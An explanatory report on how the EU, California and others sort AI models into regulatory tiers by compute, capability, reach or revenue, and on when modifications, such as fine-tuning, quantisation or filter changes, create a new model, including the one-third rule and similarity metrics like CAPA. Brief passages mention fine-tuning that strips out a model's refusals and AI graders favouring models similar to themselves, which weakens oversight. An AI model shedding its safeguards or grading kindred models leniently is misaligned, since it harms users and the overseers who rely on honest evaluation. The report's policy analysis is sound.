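# Tiered classification of AI models and disclosure of modifications to them

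## How models are sorted, and how they change afterwards

Tiered classification sorts AI models into a few classes, or tiers, and attaches duties or safeguards to each. The European Union, California and New York do this by law, and several large AI developers do it in their own safety policies. A developer whose model falls into an upper tier usually must also test it for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have worked in a similar way for decades.

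A model often changes after it is classified. Its developer keeps training it, other firms adapt it to their own work, and the company that runs it adds or removes restrictions. Some schemes therefore also require disclosure of changes. Whether a change affects the model's tier depends on what the scheme originally measured and which part of the product changed.

### Weights, compute and the layers around them

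Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called weights or parameters. A computer combines these numbers with an input to produce an output. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on advanced models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests. It can also make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, so that anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model.

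Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next ones. Fine-tuning trains existing weights further, usually on less material and for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or reading contracts. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report that pre-training took roughly 99 percent of the computing power used to develop a model when legislators first wrote compute thresholds into draft laws. By mid-2025, they report, industry observers put the share for later stages, including fine-tuning, at 10 to 20 percent.

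Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is a total amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

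The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways of estimating it. For many language models a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. An image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second running at half that speed, used about 10^23 FLOP.

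Users rarely interact with a model's weights alone. The company that runs the model begins every conversation with standing instructions that tell the model what role to play and what to refuse. Filters, often smaller models themselves, screen questions and answers and block some of them. Routing sends each request to a particular model, for instance an easy question to one that is cheaper to run or a sensitive question to a more restricted one. Access rules determine who may use the model. In spring 2026, as Sexton notes, Anthropic and OpenAI limited their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems. The instructions, filters, routing and access rules are the safeguards. Settings control such things as how long the model may reason before it answers and which tools the surrounding software (the "harness") lets it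 use. A configuration is the combination of weights, safeguards and settings under which a company offers a model.

### What can put a model in a tier

Legislators have used training compute more than any other measure to sort models. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its upper tier above 10^25 FLOP, and California sets its threshold at 10^26. Compute appeals to legislators mainly because developers allocate chips before a large run begins, so they can calculate the figure before training starts, as the European Commission expects them to. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that for several years regulators could use "scaling laws", the regular relation between compute and performance, to predict roughly how big an advance a new model would be. A run near the top also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute threshold spares small firms without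 an explicit exemption, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out.

Training compute is a poor measure of how much ability a developer got from each operation. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which reasons at length before it answers. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. The same weights also perform better with more time to reason, and training compute doesn't include that extra work. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also captures more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Sexton cites projections of 357 models above the European threshold by 2030, up from at least 30 in June 2025.

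Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute that generates artificial training data, or the compute behind a failed experiment. Eleven days after they published, the Commission answered several of these questions for Europe. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute spent on a failed experiment that only taught the staff something does not count, and neither does compute spent training the "parent" model in distillation, the technique of training one model on the outputs of another. These answers are sensible, but the last one leaves a gap because a small distilled model can inherit much of its parent's skill while its developer reports a modest compute figure. The Commission also allows a 30 percent error in the estimate, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true number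 was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Another jurisdiction may also count compute differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one place and below it in another.

A capability threshold is a tested level of ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software, and it is closer to what people worry about. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, observe that nobody can generally measure this until training is over, which leaves room for rules on release but makes rules on development hard to write. Forecasts help a little, and the Commission accepts predicted test scores from developers arguing that a model does not belong in the upper tier. For general ability, outside experts in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* propose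 combining several standard tests into a single score. They weight the tests by principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most, and compare the score with that of a reference model that the authority picks.

Tests of broad ability are hard to design, and their results depend on the test conditions, especially how long the model has to think. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not bring out its full ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more awkward problem that developers have a reason not to look for bad results if those results trigger legal duties. The public currently depends heavily on developers to look for them.

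A model's number of users is known only after release, and it keeps changing. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and proposes that companies report it monthly. The paper argues that reach matters because some harms depend on how many people use a model. A mediocre model with a political slant can shift public opinion if millions consult it, while even a very capable model with three hundred users cannot. User numbers are of little use for judging other dangers, such as a weapon recipe leaking to one person. They are also hard to measure. One API customer may be a company with a million users of its own, and surveys fail because people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Download counts for open-weight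 models are even less reliable, because they don't show how many people use each copy.

Revenue is the easiest of the four to know in advance, because a firm can look up last year's figure before it trains anything. California puts a developer in its upper class if it trains a model above the compute line and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. But revenue measures sales, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could build a very dangerous model and stay in the lower class. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to count spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustration, which is at least tied to what the firm is building. They concede the main weakness of any test based on the developer, which is that firms well behind the leaders will also have dangerous abilities once these become cheap to develop. A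 firm might also split itself up to avoid the threshold, but they answer that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. California's inclusion of affiliates does much the same.

California's SB 53, in AGORA's text, requires the state's Department of Technology to favour classification criteria that developers can apply before training or deployment, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue and compute do well on the first two requirements, but they are the criteria least directly related to actual harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a very imperfect one, and concludes that the different thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. That seems right, since compute can identify models that deserve closer scrutiny but is a poor basis for judging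 how risky they are.

### Changes to weights, safeguards and settings

If a law firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on twenty years of its own contracts, it changes the model's weights. In this field, that change is called a modification, and the firm is a downstream modifier. Developers train some of a model's safeguards into its weights, and further training can weaken them even when its purpose is harmless, so the firm may have made the model less safe without meaning to.

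A safeguard change leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, if the company behind a chat assistant tightens a filter, the assistant might refuse a question about mixing cleaning products that it answered the day before. A developer can also loosen a filter or remove it for one group of customers.

Changing a setting alters neither. For example, a student might switch the assistant from quick answers to extended reasoning, and it then solves a problem it had got wrong. Or a hosting company might move the model to chips that round numbers slightly differently, and the wording of some answers changes. Quantisation is a borderline case. It stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, which changes the weights without any training. The Commission lists quantisation, along with distillation and the merging of weights, among the reasons why it is hard to say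 where one model ends and another begins.

The changes a scheme can detect depend on its criterion. Fine-tuning slightly increases a model's total training compute, but adding a filter or letting the model think for an extra hour does not. A capability test could in principle detect all three changes if someone ran it again, while a revenue threshold would detect none of them.

The Commission holds that safeguards should not count when a model is first classified. A developer cannot avoid the upper tier by pointing to its mitigations, because the risk still has to be managed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, also covered models even when users received them with technical safeguards. Under this approach, a company can remove a filter without changing the model's tier, even though users then get a different product.

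Requiring a report on every small change to a model would be excessive. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a very strict definition of a "new model" unworkable, and doubt that a looser one would track the risks. They propose that large developers report significant new abilities at regular intervals, and also report between those intervals whenever a decision is likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever the developer calls that decision. This avoids arguments over what counts as a new model, but leaves the developer to judge, at least initially, what is substantial.

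### Four audiences for a disclosure

"Disclosure" covers several different acts, one of which is publishing information for everyone. Under SB 53, this takes the form of a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Public documents of this sort are incomplete. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI, notes that developers often redact the safety protocols they publish.

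Disclosures to regulators can be more detailed than public ones, and the public may never see them. Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer that notifies the Commission gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number.

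A firm that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know what the model can and cannot do. The EU's AI Act requires documentation for such firms, and the regulator gets that documentation only on request. Ordinary customers mostly receive release notes, version names and warnings that an old version will be withdrawn. These may tell them when a model changed but not what effect the change had. A company can fully meet its duty to one of these audiences without informing the other three.

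Four questions make it possible to compare schemes as far apart as a European regulation and an aircraft certificate:

1. What puts a model, or a product, in a tier?
2. What counts as a change to it?
3. Whom must the developer or the modifier tell?
4. Which differences stay hidden behind the same label?

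## The European Union's two tiers and its one-third rule

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers, mainly by training compute. The lower tier covers any model that can do a wide range of tasks, which includes most commercial language models. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Companies based outside Europe can also be providers.

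The Act gives a compute figure for the upper tier only. The lower figure and most of the detail on modified models come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

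### Who falls into each tier

A model probably belongs in the lower tier if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data takes roughly that much compute. The European Commission proposed a lower threshold in its consultation, but raised it after deciding that its smallest example models, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The test is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, but they do cover a model below the threshold if it is unusually versatile.

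Providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. A model does not count as open-source for this purpose if its licence bans commercial use or requires firms with many users to get an extra licence.

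The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier, where the open-source exemption no longer applies. According to the European Commission, providers of these models have additional duties. They must test the models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on from theft and attack. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will, so the notice is often due before training starts.

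Providers can contest the presumption by arguing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. They bear the burden of proof, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the upper tier, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the model can then return to the upper tier. The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission formally amends it.

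The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as upper-tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission may consider, including test results, the size of the training data, and the number of business customers and registered users.

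### The dispute over tiers and compute

In autumn 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states considered more tiers than the Act now has: common rules for all "foundation models" (an earlier name for general-purpose models), extra rules for "very capable" ones, and a separate set for "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google objected that October in a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It warned against "too many overlapping layers of stringent obligations" and complained that the boundaries between categories were unclear. It wanted negotiators to drop the "at scale" tier. If they insisted on an additional tier, Google argued, they should base it on tests of what models can do, much as regulators crash-test cars without inspecting every detail of their production.

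Google objected that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if one developer checks its data carefully and keeps testing the model for safety while the other does neither. It also pointed to small models that performed surprisingly well and to models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones. Google had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and the same paper opposed compulsory external testing and the disclosure of red-team results, but its points about compute are still fair.

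Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) made some of the same points a few weeks later in *Drawing Lines* (2023). He wrote that compute reliably predicts how well a language model guesses the next word, but that nobody had shown it predicts the results of risk tests or a model's effect on society. A single threshold also works badly for some kinds of model, because state-of-the-art image generators need far less compute than language models. A threshold that covers leading language models would miss an image generator that people use to make abusive pictures. He added that some techniques that need little compute, such as training on human feedback, change a model's behaviour a great deal.

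Bommasani wanted tiers based on demonstrated impact, following the EU's rules for online platforms, which put a platform in the strictest class once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. He conceded that regulators can measure impact only after release and that nobody had a system for tracking which products relied on which model. He proposed building one by making providers of high-risk AI systems declare the foundation models they use. He thought capability tests, Google's preferred alternative, were promising but not yet ready to be used for assigning tiers, and he expected them to improve significantly in the coming years.

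The final Act dropped the "at scale" tier and kept a compute threshold for the upper one. It also kept capability tests and user numbers as factors in designation. This is a reasonable compromise, because the threshold determines which companies must come forward, and the Commission can then use better evidence to add models below it or remove models above it. How well this works depends on whether the Commission actually designates models below the threshold.

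Later developments have weakened the link between compute and ability. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. A threshold between the two would have put the older, generally weaker model in the upper tier and its successor in the lower one. Both models are probably above the EU's threshold, so Epoch's estimate is a strong argument against using compute to rank leading models but a weaker one against using it to identify them as a group. The estimate also suggests that a dangerous model could eventually fall below the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect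 proxy for capability in its guidelines and says it will keep looking for alternatives.

### When a downstream modifier becomes a provider

Firms that adapt someone else's model rarely take on a provider's duties. The European Commission applies those duties only when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as an indication of such a change, so a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the original model's training compute.

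Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model, for instance one with 400 billion parameters trained on about 21 trillion tokens. One third of that compute is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would need to train the whole model on another seven trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A law firm that fine-tunes the same model on its contracts might use 10^21 FLOP, which is 0.002 percent of the base compute and enough to train on about 420 million tokens, or some three thousand books. This fine-tune triggers no obligations under the one-third rule, and the firm could use ten thousand times as much compute and still be below the threshold.

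Many developers keep their compute figures secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the base model's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use one third of the compute threshold for that model's tier.

| Base model | Threshold if the modifier knows the base compute | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
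| Lower tier, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The original developer's secrecy therefore makes the rule stricter for the modifier, by a factor of five in the first row and about ninety in the second. This is strange, because the modifier has no control over what the developer publishes. The stricter rule also gives a modifier with a large budget a good reason to make an estimate.

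A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes to the model and the new data it used. Its copyright policy and training summary cover only that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the base model was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure.

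The European Commission gives two main reasons for the threshold. It expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, and it thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk. It set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute because processing the same training data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

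The one-third threshold is very high by the standards of current practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that post-training takes up to 20 percent of a model's total compute, which is equal to a quarter of the compute used in pre-training. An outside firm could therefore take a raw base model, repeat everything a leading developer does to turn it into a capable assistant, and still not count as a provider. The rule is even less likely to cover a modifier that trains away a model's refusals, since that can take very little compute. The underlying test of "significant change" would allow the Commission to intervene in both cases, but a firm that relies on the published threshold would have no reason to expect it.

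A modification can also push a model's compute past the upper-tier threshold without making the modifying firm a provider. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it in the lower tier, and another firm trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification is just under one third of the original, so the firm does not become a provider. Yet the resulting model's compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, because the guidelines count the compute behind inherited weights. If the original developer had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks.

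It isn't always clear who made a modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune models through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and regards control over the weights as an important factor. A customer that never holds the weights may therefore not count as the modifier, even if it chose all the training data.

### The original developer's later training

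The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. If the developer of the 5 × 10^25 model trained it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would still consider it the same model, but an outside firm that did the same training would become the provider of a modified model.

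Most of this difference is justified. Throughout the model's lifecycle, the original developer must already keep the documentation up to date and, in the upper tier, keep assessing and reducing risks. Treating each update as a new model would produce more notifications without making anyone newly responsible. An outside firm starts with no duties towards the model, so the law needs to set a point at which the firm becomes responsible.

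The difference is harder to defend in the lower tier, where developers have no duty under these rules to assess systemic risk. They can retrain a model extensively and only have to update their paperwork, unless the model's total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates the model. Another problem is that the transitional rules give developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission extends this grace period to a model's entire lifecycle, so a developer could keep retraining an old model and argue that the later deadline still applies, while a competitor that started a new pre-training run would have to comply at once.

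The broad definition also means that "the same model" can refer to products that behave very differently. This matters little to the AI Office if the developer reports its changes properly, but it matters more to customers, who may assume that a model with the same legal identity still has the same abilities. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after training would show more directly whether it does.

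### What the Code of Practice requires when a model changes

The Act does not set out in detail how upper-tier developers should handle changes. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

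The Code's transparency chapter applies to both tiers. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form for each model and update it when the information changes, including when they release a new version. They keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so if a dispute arises over an older version of the model, the AI Office can see what the developer had on record at the time.

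The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier. Before release, a developer prepares a model report that describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power while the model answers. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Each update includes a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why.

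For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will be released within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already been through a full risk assessment. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. A model that qualifies also doesn't need new external evaluations for that risk.

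The exemption makes sense for a smaller or slightly altered version of a model that a developer has already tested thoroughly, but it relies on short tests, run by the developer, that might miss a new problem. In other respects the Code is a considerable improvement on the compute thresholds, because it covers changes in tools and thinking time that add nothing to training compute. Removing a filter would presumably also require an update if the developer had relied on it to explain why the risk was acceptable.

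The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct companies to send their model reports to the AI Office through a secure platform, and the reports are not public. Companies that haven't signed the Code must explain how they comply by other means, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's whole lifecycle.

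### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The Act has a different rule for changes to high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale.

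This definition does not depend on compute. A company that turns a tool for scheduling job interviews into one that ranks the candidates has changed the tool's purpose, even if it did not change the model's weights. A system that keeps learning from new data may change a great deal without needing a new assessment if the developer described those changes in advance. Medical device regulators have a similar arrangement.

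The definition of a substantial modification also applies to both original developers and outside firms. An original developer that makes one needs a new assessment, and an outside firm that makes one becomes the system's provider. This is fairer than the one-third rule and closer to the actual risk, but deciding whether a change affects compliance requires much more judgement than calculating a third from the relevant figures. The definition also works best for products with a definite purpose, which general-purpose models lack.

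Companies have little experience with the rule because the EU postponed most requirements for high-risk systems in 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly later. A company can therefore avoid the new requirements for longer by not making significant improvements to an old system.

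### Revision and enforcement in 2026

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The package left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold separately, but it does not appear to have changed either the threshold or the July 2025 guidelines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint, because the law firm Orrick had already compared the final text with the draft in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. Only such standards would give companies a legal presumption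 that they comply, so the Code offers less certainty.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. With so few people, the AI Office will have to rely mainly on what developers report about their own models. Draft rules from October 2026 would give the office more time to pursue a case. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a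 maximum of ten years, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests dealt with security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that providers of upper-tier models had to answer additional questions about their risk duties. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

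On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

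## Measuring whether a modified model is a new model

The EU's one-third rule measures how much work went into a modification. A regulator could instead compare how the model behaves in tests before and after the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explains how this might be done. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. AI Watch (2025), a Commission website, presented the studies as input for policy under the AI Act, but they are not Commission policy.

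The study sets no numerical threshold. It argues that no objective point exists at which an altered model becomes a different one, so policymakers have to choose. It also lacked data that would help them choose, such as how many altered models each possible threshold would cover. It proposes using the same measure whether a developer releases a changed version or a model keeps learning while people use it. The measure would therefore also apply to a developer's own updates, unlike the one-third rule.

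### Comparing capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles, which are short lists of scores for broad abilities. They take the four domains from a related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators rate the difficulty of each test question and calculate a model's score from its share of correct answers at each level.

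A regulator then needs to turn two profiles into one number. The study considers two distances, called L1 and L-infinity:

L1 = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + … + |oₙ − aₙ|

L-infinity = the largest of |o₁ − a₁|, |o₂ − a₂|, …, |oₙ − aₙ|

Here o and a are the original and altered models' scores in each domain. L1 is the sum of all the changes, and L-infinity is the largest change. Suppose the original model scores 4 in every domain. One modification produces model A, which is slightly better in every domain, and another produces model B, which is much better in one domain.

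| Model | Profile | L1 from the original | L-infinity from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | (4, 4, 4, 5.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Model A has changed more than model B when measured by L1 distance, but less when measured by L-infinity distance. A regulator that set an L1 threshold of 1.75 would treat A as a new model and B as the old one. With an L-infinity threshold of 1, it would do the opposite. Choosing the distance is therefore as much a policy decision as choosing the threshold.

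The paper recommends L1 distance because it takes every capability into account and because successive changes add up. If a developer reaches model A in four updates, each of which raises a different domain by half a point, then each update has an L1 distance of 0.5, and the distance from the original model to model A is their sum, 2.0. The L-infinity distance is 0.5 both for each update and for all four together, so it doesn't reflect the accumulated change. L1 distances no longer add up if a later update reverses an earlier one, but in that case the model has moved back towards the original.

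This is a good argument for using L1 to track many small updates. It is less convincing if the regulator's main concern is danger, because one large jump in a single ability may matter more than small gains everywhere. The paper acknowledges that L-infinity is useful for checking that no single capability has changed too much. A regulator could use both and treat a model as new if it exceeded either threshold.

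Neither distance distinguishes gains from losses. A model that got half a point worse in every domain would be as far from the original as model A, so a heavily compressed copy could count as new just because it had become less capable. The four domains are also very broad. If a firm fine-tuned a model to find flaws in one kind of software, the model's profile might hardly change. The paper argues that this is acceptable because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do, but a profile could therefore miss the narrow, dangerous skills that capability thresholds usually cover.

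### Comparing answers one by one

The study's other direct method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It uses Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a score from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement, an evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages the sums over all questions. The result is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities.

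The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by luck:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models assign to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If the number of options varies, the evaluator averages 1/(k − 1) over the questions. For a model whose confidence matches its success rate, p equals its accuracy.

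For example, two models might each have 80 percent accuracy on four-option questions, with an observed agreement of 0.75. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.013. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.653, and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative score means they agree less.

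The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree even when they have little in common. Two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy are both right on 81 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent for two models with 50 percent accuracy. Goel and colleagues also wanted to improve on "error consistency", an older measure that records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Under that measure, two models that always give different wrong answers count as perfectly similar.

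A fixed CAPA threshold would be awkward for a regulator because a model's score against an identical copy of itself depends on how certain it is of its answers. The score is 1 only if the model is completely certain of every answer. If it always gives 80 percent probability to the correct option and divides the rest evenly among the others, the score is exactly 0, even though nothing has changed. The regulator would have to compare the altered model's score against the original with the original's score against itself, or use a simpler version of CAPA that counts only each model's chosen answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the simpler version predicts later behaviour less well.

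The evidence that CAPA reflects behaviour comes mainly from experiments in which AI models graded other models. Goel and colleagues found that the graders gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent for a larger Llama model from Meta. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent against 41. These results support using CAPA on modified models only indirectly, because the experiments compared different released models and not a model with its own fine-tuned copy.

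CAPA and the capability profile can give different results. A modified model might answer the same share of questions correctly at every level of difficulty, but not the same questions, which would lower its CAPA score and leave its profile unchanged. If it instead did far better on the hardest questions and answered the rest as before, its profile would change more than its CAPA score. CAPA also depends heavily on which questions the evaluator picks. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore prefer profiles for a general rule and consider CAPA more useful for detecting narrow changes in a particular subject.

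### Predicting the change from compute and data

Testing every altered model takes time and money, so the study also considers proxies, which are facts about a modification that might predict its effect. They include the compute and money spent, the amount and variety of the data, and the "strength" of the change, such as the number of weights it affects. The one-third rule relies on one such proxy. It would miss some modifications entirely, such as quantisation, for which the study treats neither compute nor data as a useful measure.

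Pacchiardi and colleagues say that the link between these proxies and behaviour still needs evidence. Fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency, so the same compute can have different effects. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, trains a small set of added weights and takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so an amount of compute too small to improve a model much might still damage it badly.

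The paper proposes experiments to test how well proxies predict changes in a model's capabilities. Researchers would choose one kind of modification, vary its amount systematically across several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. The regulator would base a threshold on the proxy only if it predicted these changes well. One suggested experiment, which the paper does not carry out, is to quantise three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight.

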